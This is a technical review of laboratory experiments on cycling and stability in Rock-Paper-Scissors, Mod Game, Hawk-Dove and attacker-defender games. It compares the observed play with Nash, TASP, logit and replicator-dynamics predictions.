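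The loops in S should have died out. Amplitude fell from the first period to the last in all twelve groups that played S in continuous time, but it levelled off at around 0.01, which left play about 0.1 from equilibrium. Amplitude also fell in ten of the twelve groups that played U_a, so some of the decline in S may come from practice rather than the game's stability.

In the discrete pure treatment, much of the measured amplitude may not come from cycles at all. Suppose that eight players choose independently with probabilities of ¼, ¼ and ½. The expected squared distance from equilibrium is then

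(¼ × ¾ + ¼ × ¾ + ½ × ½)/8 = 0.078.

If players instead choose with the average frequencies observed in S, the amplitude rises to about 0.09, close to the measured 0.093. The same calculation for U_a also gives about 0.09, compared with a measured 0.129. Chance can therefore account for nearly all of the amplitude in S but not in U_a.

### Errors and step size as an explanation

Cason and colleagues attributed the small cycles in U_a and U_b to errors and the lasting loops in S to large steps. In the 2012 working paper, they discussed errors but had not yet added the step-size analysis, so that analysis was not a prediction of the results.

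They ranked the treatments by step size, from smallest to largest, as continuous slow, continuous instant, discrete mixed and discrete pure. Amplitude rose in that order in S, but in U_a it was higher in continuous instant than in discrete mixed. The high amplitude in discrete pure only weakly supports the theory, because restricting eight people to one action each adds random variation whatever their step size.

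The continuous slow treatment is the hardest case for the step-size explanation. A player's mixture could move only 2% of the distance between two corners before the heat map changed. With steps that small, the logit model predicts that S will settle unless precision is well above 1. Cason and colleagues illustrated the cycles in U_a with precisions of 0.2 and 0.5, and said the observed amplitudes were consistent with such low values.

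Slow reactions could have much the same effect as larger steps. A player who takes a second to respond to a change can move a tenth of the way between corners on outdated information. That is about the largest step at which S settles at a precision of 0.5. Random choices in a group of eight could also keep play circling, as in the matching-pennies experiments, but the equation behind Cason and colleagues' simulations does not include them. Both explanations predict persistent loops in S, and the amplitude figures cannot distinguish between them.

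Wang and colleagues' comparison of adjustment rules provides a more independent test of the errors. They compared the speed and rotation predicted in each cell of the triangle with those observed in the continuous instant treatment. The table gives the correlations for exact best response and for the logit rule at three levels of precision. (They report the amount of noise, which is 1 divided by the precision.)

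| | Speed in U_a | Rotation in U_a | Speed in S | Rotation in S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact best response | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Logit, precision 1 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Logit, precision 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Logit, precision 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.45 |

Assuming that players make frequent errors greatly improves predictions of how fast a group moves. Under exact best response, a group moves towards the best corner just as fast when the advantage is one point as when it is thirty. Real groups moved very little near the equilibrium, where the payoffs are almost equal, and faster near the edges.

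However, the best-fitting precision, 0.1, is a problem for Cason and colleagues' explanation. It is below the threshold of about 0.18, so the smooth logit dynamics would settle even in U_a. Wang and colleagues tried only powers of ten, and the values Cason and colleagues used fall between 0.1 and 1, so a finer search might find a precision that fits the speeds and also produces lasting cycles. Without such a value, the evidence favours frequent errors but does not show that errors of that size leave U_a unstable.

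### Average play

In the unstable games, the TASP predicted average play better than Nash equilibrium did in four of the five treatments. The table gives the average shares and their straight-line distance from each prediction. It swaps the first two actions of U_b so that the rows are comparable. The TASP is not a prediction for S, but the distances are useful for comparison.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Distance from Nash | Distance from TASP |
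|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.079 |
| TASP of U_a | 0.242 | 0.310 | 0.449 | 0.079 | 0 |
| U_a, continuous slow | 0.228 | 0.281 | 0.491 | 0.039 | 0.053 |
| U_a, continuous instant | 0.247 | 0.318 | 0.435 | 0.094 | 0.017 |
| U_a, discrete mixed | 0.225 | 0.342 | 0.433 | 0.117 | 0.040 |
| U_a, discrete pure | 0.205 | 0.337 | 0.458 | 0.107 | 0.047 |
| U_b, continuous slow | 0.240 | 0.303 | 0.457 | 0.069 | 0.011 |
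| S, continuous slow | 0.236 | 0.265 | 0.500 | 0.021 | 0.068 |
| S, continuous instant | 0.226 | 0.269 | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.070 |
| S, discrete mixed | 0.242 | 0.294 | 0.464 | 0.057 | 0.022 |
| S, discrete pure | 0.247 | 0.320 | 0.433 | 0.097 | 0.020 |

Cason and colleagues' statistical tests rejected Nash equilibrium in all nine treatments. They rejected the TASP in two of the five treatments where it applies, the continuous slow and discrete mixed treatments of game U_a.

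The TASP was unsuccessful only in U_a in continuous slow, although every recorded crossing there was counter-clockwise. A clear cycle therefore doesn't guarantee that average play is near the TASP, which is the average over a cycle of a particular size and shape, the Shapley triangle. The cycles in this treatment were much smaller than that triangle.

The fixed speed of movement also changes the prediction. The TASP assumes that the population slows down as it approaches a corner. If all eight players moved together at constant speed and always headed for the best corner, they would follow the same triangle but divide their time differently among its sides. Their average would be about 28% Rock, 31% Paper and 41% Scissors, which is even further from what the players did.

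The two slow treatments, U_a and U_b, show how uncertain these averages are. Both treatments use the same game with different labels, yet play was closer to Nash equilibrium in one and to the TASP in the other. When the labels are matched, the two averages differ by 0.042, more than half the distance between the Nash and TASP predictions.

The results for the stable game, S, also weaken the case for the TASP. In both discrete treatments, play in S was closer to the TASP of U_a than to Nash equilibrium, although S has no Shapley triangle. Something other than an unstable cycle must have raised the share of Paper and lowered the share of Scissors.

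Errors could have done so. Solving for the quantal response equilibrium (QRE) of each game gives these shares:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, precision 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| S, precision 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| U_a, precision 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| U_a, precision 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

The QREs of S are close to average play in its two discrete treatments. In U_a, a QRE is closer to average play than either Nash equilibrium or the TASP in continuous slow (at a precision of 0.2) and in discrete pure (at 0.1). The TASP is much closer than these QREs in U_a's continuous instant treatment and in U_b. Cason and colleagues compared their averages with Nash equilibrium, the TASP and equal shares of all three actions, but not with a QRE. Choosing the precision after seeing the data also gives QRE an advantage, because the TASP has no parameter to adjust.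 The averages favour the TASP over exact Nash equilibrium in the unstable games, but this could also be due to errors.

### Average payoffs

The predicted average payoff is 48 points at Nash equilibrium and 51.1 on the Shapley triangle of U_a and U_b.

| | Continuous slow | Continuous instant | Discrete mixed | Discrete pure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 48.03 | 47.59 | 47.95 | 47.57 |
| U_a | 49.08 | 49.82 | 49.70 | 50.71 |
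| U_b | 48.81 | | | |

In the unstable games, payoffs were significantly above 48 in all five treatments and significantly below 51.1 in all but discrete pure. They were also significantly higher in U_a than in S under each way of moving. Cason and colleagues wrote that payoffs were closer to the TASP prediction in four of the five unstable treatments, but their figures show this in three, because payoffs in both slow treatments were closer to 48.

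The higher payoffs support the evolutionary prediction but say little about the shape of the cycle. Let r and p again be the deviations of Rock and Paper from one quarter. If a group swings around the equilibrium and those deviations average zero, its average payoff against itself is

- 48 plus the average of 6(9r² + 4rp + 3p²) in U_a
- 48 minus the average of 6(3r² + 4rp + 9p²) in S.

These brackets come from the test for an evolutionarily stable strategy and are always positive away from equilibrium. Any swings around the equilibrium, regular or not, therefore raise the group's average payoff in U_a and lower it in S. Payoffs in S were significantly below 48 in the continuous instant and discrete pure treatments, which fits this calculation but not exact Nash play.

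## Rock-Paper-Scissors and related games played in rounds

Experimenters can change the stability of the equilibrium in Rock-Paper-Scissors by changing the payoff for a win. Suppose a loss pays 0, a draw pays 1 and a win pays a, which is greater than 1. At the Nash equilibrium, people play each action a third of the time for any value of a, and they earn (1 + a)/3 on average. This is more than a draw pays if a is above 2, so by the test used for games S and U_a, the equilibrium is stable when a is above 2 and unstable when a is below 2. When a = 2, the game is ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors, in which the two players' payoffs always add up to the same total.

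### Distance from equilibrium

In an experiment at the University of California, San Diego, published in 2015, 360 students played in 30 groups of 12 for 100 rounds. Ten groups played at each of three values of a: 1.1, 2 and 4. In each round, each player's choice was matched against the choices of all 11 others in the group. After every round, players in half of the groups saw their own payoff and how many people had chosen each action. Players in the other half saw only their own payoff and the group's average.

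The researchers measured distance from equilibrium as the number of players who would have to switch to leave four on each action. A split of 8, 3 and 1 has a distance of 4, and the largest possible distance is 8. Twelve people who choose at random rarely split evenly, so the right benchmark is not zero. If n is the number who choose a given action, the average distance under random choice is

3 × E[max(n − 4, 0)] = 1.91.

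Over 100 rounds, a group that randomises with the equilibrium probabilities has a 95% chance of averaging between 1.70 and 2.11. Nine of the ten groups at a = 1.1 averaged more than 2.11. Of the 20 groups at a = 2 or a = 4, 19 were within the range and one was below it.

Treating each group as one observation, the researchers found that the difference between a = 1.1 and each of the other games was significant at the 0.1% level. It was also significant under each kind of feedback separately. A slow start does not explain the difference, because it remained in the last 50 rounds and when the researchers left out each group's rounds before its first even split. They concluded that Nash equilibrium is a useful approximation when it is stable and less reliable when it is not.

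Nash equilibrium predicts the same distance in all three games, so the observed difference is direct evidence for the evolutionary prediction. Players in the other two games did not necessarily randomise, however. In the groups that saw only payoffs, more players tended to choose Paper in the round after many had chosen Rock, and the other actions followed the same pattern, at all three values of a. A group can therefore cycle through the actions while staying no further from equilibrium than a group that chooses at random.

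Cooperation may also have contributed to the distance at a = 1.1. If everyone plays the same action, each player earns 1 per opponent instead of 0.7, and a player who switches to the action that beats it gains only 0.1. Players who noticed this could have deliberately chosen the same action, without any cycle. In the groups that saw the full distribution of choices, a test for cycles was significant at a = 2 and a = 4 but not at a = 1.1.

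### Finding slow rotation in noisy rounds

Researchers at Zhejiang University looked for rotation directly, using longer sessions and giving players less information. Xu and colleagues had twelve groups of six play the ordinary game for 300 rounds under random pairwise matching. Players saw only their own payoff and their opponent's action. Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, reported on 60 such groups, twelve at each of five values of a. The twelve at a = 2 appear to be the groups from the first paper, since the results nearly match group by group and the same three groups rotate in the wrong direction, so the second paper extends the first to other payoffs but does not replicate it.

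Xu and colleagues counted crossings of a tripwire. Wang and colleagues instead plotted the 28 possible states on a triangle and measured the angle between the lines from its centre to the states in two successive rounds. This angle is the rotation from one round to the next, and adding up the angles gives the net number of laps.

Suppose a group has three players on Rock, two on Paper and one on Scissors. If one Rock player switches to Paper, the group's mix of choices turns 60° in the predicted direction, from Rock to Paper to Scissors. If a Paper player switches to Scissors instead, it turns 60° the other way. Because one player's choice can turn the mix this far in either direction, a steady rotation is visible only when the turns are added up over many rounds.

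The table gives the average rotation in laps per round.

| Payoff for a win | All rounds | First 150 rounds | Last 150 rounds | Groups turning the predicted way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.031 | 0.026 | 0.036 | 11 of 11 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 0.019 | 0.034 | 9 of 12 |
| 4 | 0.031 | 0.028 | 0.035 | 11 of 12 |
| 9 | 0.022 | 0.016 | 0.027 | 9 of 12 |
| 100 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.023 | 8 of 12 |

All five averages in the second column are significantly above zero. Wang and colleagues left out one group at a = 1.1, in which all six players chose Rock in every round after the 72nd. That group clearly cooperated, and the same kind of cooperation could have increased the distances in San Diego.

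The rotation did not fade with experience. Xu and colleagues counted an average of 1.1 net laps per group in the first 100 rounds of the ordinary game and 4.3 in the last 100.

The speed of rotation fits the replicator dynamics less well than its direction does. Near the equilibrium, the eigenvalues of these games are

(2 − a)/6 ± (a/(2√3)) i,

so rotation should speed up in proportion to a. The researchers paid less per point when a was higher, in proportion to 1/(1 + a), to keep expected earnings the same. In terms of money, the predicted speed still nearly doubles between a = 1.1 and a = 100. The measured speed was lower at a = 100, although Wang and colleagues found no significant relationship between speed and a.

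### How winners and losers turn the group

Individual players did not switch more often in the direction their group rotated. *Incentive and stability in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang and Xu, 2014) analysed the same experiment together with 24 more groups. At a = 2, players repeated their last action 44% of the time, moved forward (Rock to Paper, Paper to Scissors or Scissors to Rock) 27.9% of the time and moved backward 28.2% of the time. At a = 100, they moved backward more often than forward (32.7% against 28.6%), although the groups still rotated forward on average.

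Switching rates like these would produce almost no rotation if each player's choice depended only on their own last action. Wang and colleagues instead explained the cycles by conditional response, in which the chance of repeating or changing an action depends on whether it has just won, tied or lost. According to Zhou's (2016) summary of the data in *The Rock-Paper-Scissors Game*, players were most likely to repeat an action after a win and least likely after a loss.

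A small example shows why this is enough. Suppose players repeat their action 50% of the time after a win, 40% after a tie and 30% after a loss. Those who switch choose either of the other actions with equal probability, so nobody prefers one direction. If four of six players have just chosen Rock, one Paper and one Scissors, random pairing gives the following:

| | Players | Chance of a win | Chance of a tie | Chance of a loss | Chance of repeating | Expected players next round |
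|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 4 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 40% | 2.20 |
| Paper | 1 | 80% | 0% | 20% | 46% | 1.99 |
| Scissors | 1 | 20% | 0% | 80% | 34% | 1.81 |

The 1.99 for Paper is the sum of the 0.46 expected to stay, half of the 2.4 expected to leave Rock, and half of the 0.66 expected to leave Scissors. Paper is slightly ahead of Scissors because the Paper player probably won and the Scissors player probably lost. By the same reasoning, a surplus of Paper puts Scissors slightly ahead, and a surplus of Scissors puts Rock slightly ahead.

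Paper's expected lead is only 0.18 of a player, too small to see in a single round because chance makes the lead vary with a standard deviation of about 1.9. Over many rounds the random variation largely cancels out, leaving the lead, and a group following this rule would complete a net lap roughly every 40 rounds. Zhou reports that the real groups completed one lap in about 35 rounds.

In their supplement, Wang and colleagues show that when switching has no preferred direction, the group rotates forward whenever losers are more likely to switch than winners. When they removed the directional preferences from the measured probabilities but kept the measured chances of repeating an action, the model still predicted 0.015 to 0.024 laps per round, more than half of what it predicted with those preferences.

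The group can therefore rotate forward even when individuals move backward. Wang and Xu calculated the effect of each kind of switch separately. Switches by losers turn the group forward and switches by winners turn it backward, whichever way the players switch. After a tie, the group turns in the same direction as the switch.

### What conditional response explains

With all the measured probabilities, the model predicts 0.035, 0.026, 0.030, 0.018 and 0.017 laps per round for the five games, close to the observed speeds. It also predicts fairly well which groups rotate faster. Wang and colleagues adjusted no parameters to fit the cycles, but they measured the probabilities in the same rounds as the cycles, so these predictions were not forecasts of new data.

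In each round, players learned only their opponent's action and their own payoff. A player who knows their own action can infer both from whether they won, tied or lost, so the model includes nearly everything a player could have learned from the previous round. Its accuracy suggests that earlier rounds and the names of the actions matter little for rotation, but does not explain why people respond as they do. Zhou calls the model phenomenological and says it lacks an account of how learning changes the probabilities.

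It is still more realistic than the logit model that Xu and colleagues fitted to the ordinary game. They matched the observed frequency by setting the model's precision parameter to 0.20. At that value, the model predicts that people choose the better of two actions 55% of the time if it pays one point more. But the model assumes players respond to the whole group's choices, which players could not see.

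When a was 2 or more, losers most often switched to the action that would have beaten their opponent. They must have considered what the opponent had done, because a rule of repeating successful actions and abandoning unsuccessful ones gives a loser no reason to prefer one of the other two actions.

These groups also provide some evidence about stability. Wang and Xu calculated where a group would move on average from each state, and found that these destinations were closer to equilibrium when a was higher. Most of the change came between a = 1 and a = 2. However, players also repeated their actions more often at low a, which would keep a group near its current state even if payoffs did not push it outwards.

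Average earnings avoid this problem. At a = 1.1, players earned 0.009 points per round more than the 0.7 expected at equilibrium, with a standard error of 0.004. Only extra ties can raise the average in this game, so about 35% of pairings must have ended in ties instead of 33%. This tie rate implies that the average squared distance from equilibrium was about 15% larger than under random choice. The effect is in the same direction as the San Diego result, but it is small and only about two standard errors from zero.

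### A game with 24 choices

With only three actions, someone who thinks three steps ahead chooses the same action as someone who does not think ahead at all. Frey and Goldstone (2013), in *Cyclic Game Dynamics Driven by Iterated Reasoning*, reduced this ambiguity by using 24 choices. In their Mod Game, players choose a number from 1 to 24 and earn a point for each other player whose number is exactly one lower, with 1 counting as one above 24.

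The analysis covered 22 groups of two to ten psychology students, 123 people in all. Each group played 200 rounds, with six seconds for each choice, and players saw everyone's choices and earnings after every round. In 12 of the groups, the rule was reversed, so each number beat the one above it.

For groups of these sizes, the only Nash equilibrium is to choose each of the 24 numbers with equal probability. Frey and Goldstone point out that quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchy, a model in which people reason to different limited depths, also predict uniform play.

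Over a whole session, players chose the numbers about equally often. But from one round to the next, they tended to jump ahead by four to eight numbers, averaging 4.7. At that rate, a player goes round the circle about every five rounds, or nearly 40 times in a session. Players jumped in the opposite direction when the scoring rule was reversed. They also bunched together and earned more than they would have by choosing randomly.

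Some groups did not follow this pattern. Two made choices that were hard to distinguish from random ones. Another kept speeding up until its jumps carried it past the halfway point, and it was in effect going backward.

Frey and Goldstone argued that the jumps came from iterated reasoning, or reasoning about other people's reasoning. If the others chose 10, a player who expects them to stay there does best to choose 11. A player who expects them to reason this way and move to 11 does best to choose 12. The average jump was larger than the one number that players would move by best replying to the last round.

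Their estimate of the depth of reasoning is less convincing. They counted two numbers as one step of reasoning, which makes the average jump 2.35 steps, within the range of zero to three found in most games. But players score by being one number ahead, and if each number counts as one step, the average is nearly five steps, well above that range. They conceded that six seconds was probably too short for players to work through the whole chain of reasoning, and suggested that players might have used the layout of the circle as a shortcut.

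### Reacting or thinking ahead

The jumps in the Mod Game could not come from players who respond only to what would have paid in the last round, but they could come from players who learn a pattern. If a group has been jumping four numbers at a time, someone who notices this can jump five without thinking about anyone's reasons.

Frey and Goldstone replied that people tracking a pattern could follow it at any speed, whereas most groups jumped fewer than 12 numbers at a time. But if players begin with small jumps and learn gradually, their jumps may still be small after 200 rounds. The average jump grew by 1.7 numbers over a session. Either account could explain this, because the best reply to a group that jumps four numbers is to jump five, so people who learn the rhythm should speed up too. The cycles were clearer in the second half of the session, which gives some support to learning.

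Computer opponents would provide a better test. After playing in a group that jumps five numbers at a time, a person could play against computers that she knows will repeat their last choices. She should immediately switch to moving one number ahead if she reasons about her opponents, but she may keep jumping five for a while if she has learned a rhythm.

Hiding the group's choices would also help distinguish conditional response from reasoning about what the group will do next, because a player needs to know the group's current choices for the latter but only their own result for the former. The Zhejiang groups rotated even though no player could see the group's choices.

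The Zhejiang data cannot show whether players responded to their payoff or to the opponent's action. A winner who repeats Rock may do so because Rock won or because it is the best reply to the opponent's Scissors. Under mean matching, these two rules can lead to different choices, because an action can earn more than the group's average without being the best reply to the group.

The San Diego experiment used mean matching, and its results under two kinds of feedback suggest that people may do some of both. Players who saw only payoffs were 14.1 percentage points more likely to repeat an action if it had earned more than the group's average. For players who saw the full distribution, the researchers counted how many steps each choice was ahead of the previous round's most popular action. These players were 3.2 percentage points more likely to keep the same number of steps if their payoff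 had not fallen. People with more information may therefore learn by trial and error how many steps ahead to go.

### Simultaneous choices and few laps

The cycling at a = 4, 9 and 100 does not show that those equilibria are unstable. When everyone chooses at once, a group moves in large steps, which can keep even a stable game cycling. Random choices can also keep a group cycling, as in the matching-pennies experiments. They do so in the six-player example, where the rule alone would cut the expected surplus of Rock players from two to 0.2 in a single round.

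Even if all six players in a group chose at random for 300 rounds, their net rotation would typically be about four laps in one direction or the other. The Zhejiang groups averaged between five and nine laps, depending on the game. At that speed, a single group would need about 250 rounds before its expected rotation was twice the typical variation from chance.

The groups differed by more than chance would produce, so combining them helps less than this calculation suggests. At a = 2, the standard deviation between groups was almost nine laps. The Mod Game's players cycled about seven times as fast, which makes their cycles easier to detect. At the Zhejiang speed, players would complete about half a lap in 20 choices, the number in each discrete period of the heat-map experiment.

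## Hawk-Dove and attacker-defender games

Hawk-Dove experiments can change the stability of the mixed equilibrium by changing who plays whom, whereas the Rock-Paper-Scissors experiments changed the payoffs. With the same payoff matrix, play moves toward the mixed equilibrium within a single population but away from it when members of one group meet only members of another. Attacker-defender games always have two groups, and stability depends on how much players gain by making the same choice as others in their group.

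### One matrix, two flows

Hawk-Dove represents a contest over something valuable, in which a hawk fights and a dove gives way. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, used these payoffs, with the row player's listed first:

| | Hawk | Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 0, 0 | 15, 3 |
| Dove | 3, 15 | 9, 9 |

If a share s of opponents play Hawk, Hawk earns 15 − 15s and Dove earns 9 − 6s. Hawk's advantage is 6 − 9s, which is positive when s is below two thirds and zero when s equals two thirds. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each player therefore chooses Hawk with probability two thirds and earns 5 on average. The game also has two pure equilibria, in which one player chooses Hawk and earns 15 while the other chooses Dove and earns 3. These calculations do not show which of the three equilibria people will play.

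When players are matched within one population, s is both the share of hawks they face and the share of them who play hawk. Under any rule in which the action with the higher payoff gains players, s rises when it is below two thirds and falls when it is above. Play converges to the mixed equilibrium from every state in which both actions are in use, as in Sandholm's version of the game.

With two populations, Hawk's advantage in each group depends on the share of hawks in the other. Let u and w be the amounts by which the two groups' shares of hawks exceed two thirds. Near the mixed equilibrium, the replicator dynamics become

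du/dt = −2w, dw/dt = −2u.

The sum u + w therefore shrinks like e^(−2t), while the difference u − w grows like e^(2t). This makes the mixed equilibrium a saddle, which attracts in one direction and repels in another. Two groups with exactly the same share of hawks would approach it, just as a single population does. If the groups differ at all, the difference grows until one group is all hawks and the other all doves.

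The early path can look like convergence to the mixed equilibrium. Suppose that half of group 1 and 40% of group 2 start as hawks, and that both groups follow the best response dynamics. If each player revises once per unit of time on average, the shares of hawks are:

| Time | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 45% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 60% | 63% |
| 1.4 | 88% | 22% | 55% |
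| 3.4 | 98% | 3% | 51% |

At first Hawk has the higher payoff in both groups, so the share playing Hawk rises in both. Once that share reaches two thirds in group 1, Dove becomes the better action in group 2 while Hawk remains better in group 1, so the gap between the two shares widens from then on.

### The same players under both kinds of matching

Oprea and colleagues ran eight sessions with students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, seven with 12 players and one with 10. Each session had 20 periods of 120 seconds. For ten consecutive periods, everyone played against everyone else (one population), and for the other ten, each half of the players played only against the other half (two populations). Four sessions began with one population and four with two. The researchers told players that both arrangements were possible but not which one was in use, and the payoff matrix and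 screen were the same in both.

Players could switch actions at any moment, with payoffs set by mean matching. The computer assigned each player a random action at the start of every period. The table compares predictions with end-of-period estimates, which Oprea and colleagues obtained by fitting linear trends. Separation is the share of hawks in the more hawkish group minus the share in the other.

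| | One population, predicted | One population, estimated | Two populations, predicted | Two populations, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawks overall | 67% | 69% | 50% | 58% |
| Separation | 21 points | 23 points | 100 points | 60 points |
| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 56% | 55% | 100% | 77% |

The predicted separation for one population is 21 percentage points, the average difference in the share of hawks between two groups of six players who choose Hawk independently with probability two thirds. The overall share of hawks reached two thirds within a few seconds and stayed close to it.

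As in Friedman's experiments, many players mostly stayed with one action. In the study's working paper, Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2010) estimated that about half of the players spent at least 80% of a period on the same action.

With two populations, the gap between the two groups' hawk shares grew from about 33 percentage points at the start of the fitted trend to 60 at the end, or roughly a quarter of a point per second. By then about 88% of one group and 28% of the other were hawks. The split was incomplete, but in 71 of 72 periods (excluding each session's first two-population period), one group finished above two thirds hawks and the other below. If the groups' shares had varied independently around two thirds, only about half of the periods would have ended that way.

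The payoffs help explain why the hawkish groups came closer to the prediction. A hawk facing only doves would lose 6 points by switching, while a dove facing only hawks would lose 3. Doves also had a reason to resist, since a player in the dovish group would earn five times as much if the groups exchanged roles.

In a game with a single mixed equilibrium, average play near that equilibrium may come from a general habit, such as using every action about equally often. Here the same people behaved differently in the same payoff matrix when only their opponents changed. A taste for aggression or a dislike of unequal earnings cannot by itself explain that change. Nash equilibrium cannot explain it either without a further rule for choosing among equilibria, because both outcomes are equilibria of the two-player game.

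### Which group becomes the hawks

Because the starting actions were random, they could be used to test whether the initial state determines which group becomes the hawks. In 39 two-population periods, one group started with more than two thirds of its players choosing hawk and the other with less. Players who switch to the better-paid action widen this gap from the outset, so the group that starts above two thirds should become the hawks. It did in 28 of the 39 periods.

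The previous period also mattered. When the random start favoured the group that had been more hawkish last time, that group won again in 17 of 19 periods. When it favoured the other group, that group won in only 11 of 20.

In 19 further periods, the groups started with different shares of hawks, but not on opposite sides of two thirds. The replicator dynamics still predict a win for the group with more hawks. That group won only 7 times, while the previous period's winner won again in 16. Players evidently carried expectations from one period to the next, and rules based only on current payoffs omit these expectations.

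Oprea and colleagues suggested that some players also engaged in vendettas, playing Hawk at a cost to themselves to hurt the other group. Their evidence was that the overall share of hawks rose sharply early on, to two thirds or above, and then declined. But the best response path in the table also rises to almost two thirds before it falls, so vendettas are not needed to explain a rise of that size. They could explain why the share rose further, and why the rise was largest in the later periods.

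By Oprea and colleagues' count, two-population groups in Friedman's short runs of Hawk-Dove stayed within two players of the mixed equilibrium in 81% of cases and came within one player of the predicted pure equilibrium in only 14%. These figures may still be consistent with the evolutionary prediction. If the two populations start with similar shares of hawks, they should move towards the mixed equilibrium, which is a saddle point, before they separate, and a short run may end during that first stage.

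### Between one population and two

Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games*, studied cases between one population and two separate populations. Each player belonged to one of two groups, played against both groups at once, and had to use the same action against both. The payoff from the other group had a weight of κ and the payoff from the player's own group a weight of 1 − κ, so κ = 0 corresponds to one population and κ = 1 to two separate populations.

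They used the same matrix as Oprea and colleagues. If x and y are the shares of hawks in the two groups, Hawk's advantage in the first group is

6 − 9[(1 − κ)x + κy].

Under the replicator dynamics, the difference between the groups grows at a rate of 2(2κ − 1) near the mixed equilibrium, so it shrinks when κ is below one half and widens when κ is above one half. An excess of hawks in one group makes Hawk less attractive in both groups, and the difference widens if this effect is stronger in the other group.

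The predicted tipping value is therefore κ = ½. Just above it, one group should consist entirely of hawks and the other should be one third hawks, so the predicted separation jumps from zero to two thirds. As κ rises further, the mixed group's share of hawks falls according to

y = (⅔ − κ)/(1 − κ).

It reaches zero at κ = ⅔. Between the two values, play should settle in a state where one group is mixed and the other is all hawks. Neither the one-population nor the two-population game has such a state.

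Benndorf and colleagues ran six sessions in Düsseldorf, each with two groups of 12. Each session had six 210-second periods, one at each of six values of κ, in varying order. They formed new groups for each period and measured separation over its last 60 seconds.

| κ | Predicted separation | Observed separation |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.2 and 0.4 | 0 | 0 to 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.31, 0.37 and 0.65 in three sessions, about 0.15 in the others |
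| 0.8 | 1 | 0.45 in one session, 0.70 to 0.95 in the others |
| 1 | 1 | 0.93 on average |

The experiment supports a tipping value above 0.4, but the sessions did not all tip at the same value. At κ = 0.6, three sessions had begun to separate clearly, while the other three looked much as they had at lower values. By 0.8 all six had separated, although one only partly. Benndorf and colleagues tested κ in steps of 0.2, so they could not locate the tipping value more precisely.

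Slow separation may explain the late tipping. By the formula above, the difference between groups grows a fifth as fast at κ = 0.6 as at κ = 1. Groups that had not separated after 210 seconds may still have been near an unstable equilibrium.

Errors could also raise the tipping value itself. Under the logit dynamics, the growth rate near the mixed equilibrium is approximately 2λ(2κ − 1) − 1, so the groups separate only if

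κ > ½ + 1/(4λ).

This value is 0.6 at a precision of 2.5 and 0.75 at a precision of 1. If players were more careful in some sessions than in others, the sessions would tip at different values.

Benndorf and Martínez-Martínez (2017), in *Perturbed best response dynamics in a hawk dove game*, derived two further effects of errors and found both in their data. Errors lead to fewer hawks than the mixed equilibrium predicts where that equilibrium is stable, and to less extreme separation where it is not. For the matrix used here, a precision of 1 lowers the share of hawks at which a single population settles from 67% to about 61%. But Oprea and colleagues found no shortage of hawks with the same matrix, so errors of a fixed size cannot explain both experiments.

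The coupled design tests whether behaviour differs between matching rules and how it depends on the strength of the destabilising force. Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2021) later extended the theory to all symmetric two-action games and tested 48 variants. They again found that the predictions largely held, with some systematic deviations.

### When players see only a few opponents

The prediction that two populations must separate depends on players responding to the whole opposing group. Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2021) showed in *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games* that this prediction can fail if players best reply to small samples of opponents' actions.

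In a different Hawk-Dove game, Hawk has a higher payoff than Dove whenever fewer than 90% of opponents are hawks. Half of the players observe one opponent before revising their strategy, and half observe nine. Suppose group 1 is almost all hawks and group 2 is almost all doves.

If 1% of group 1 deviates to Dove, about 5% of revising players in group 2 see one of those doves. A single dove makes Hawk the best reply even to a sample of nine, because only 89% of the sample are then hawks. If 1% of group 2 deviates to Hawk, the only revising players in group 1 who respond are the 0.5% whose sample is a single hawk. The product of the two responses is 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, which is greater than 1, so the deviations grow and the split breaks down.

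With the laboratory matrix, a single dove makes Hawk the best reply only in a sample of one or two. In a sample of three, Hawk and Dove tie. If half of the players observe one opponent and half observe two, the product is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so deviations shrink and the split persists.

Arigapudi and colleagues argued that the existing experiments favoured separation by showing players the exact payoff of each action. Oprea and colleagues showed players their current payoff but not what the other action would earn, though players could work that out from the matrix and the average choice of their opponents, which were also on the screen. Arigapudi and colleagues proposed an experiment in which each player sees only the behaviour of their own opponent. Their model predicts that the two groups would then stay mixed if the mixed equilibrium has a high enough share of hawks.

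### Coordination in attacker-defender games

In *Coordination and Evolutionary Dynamics*, Stephenson (2018) varied stability without changing the equilibrium or the matching. Ten attackers and ten defenders each choose between two targets. Attackers do better at a target with few defenders, and defenders do better at a target with many attackers. Players may also earn more when others in their own group choose the same target.

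An attacker earns M times the share of defenders at the other target, plus a coordination payment of C times the share of attackers at the attacker's own target. A defender earns M times the share of attackers at the defender's own target, plus C times the share of defenders there. Without the coordination payment, the game is a form of matching pennies. As long as M is larger than C, the only Nash equilibrium is for both groups to split evenly between the two targets.

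Suppose M is $2.60 a minute and C is $2.40, and 70% of attackers choose target 1 while defenders split evenly between the two targets. Attackers earn about $2.98 a minute at target 1 and $2.02 at target 2, so more of them should switch to target 1. Defenders earn $3.02 at target 1 and $1.98 at target 2, so they should switch to target 1 too. Attackers have reason to leave only after enough defenders have arrived. If C were zero and M were $5, attackers would earn $2.50 at either target and have no reason to gather at target 1.

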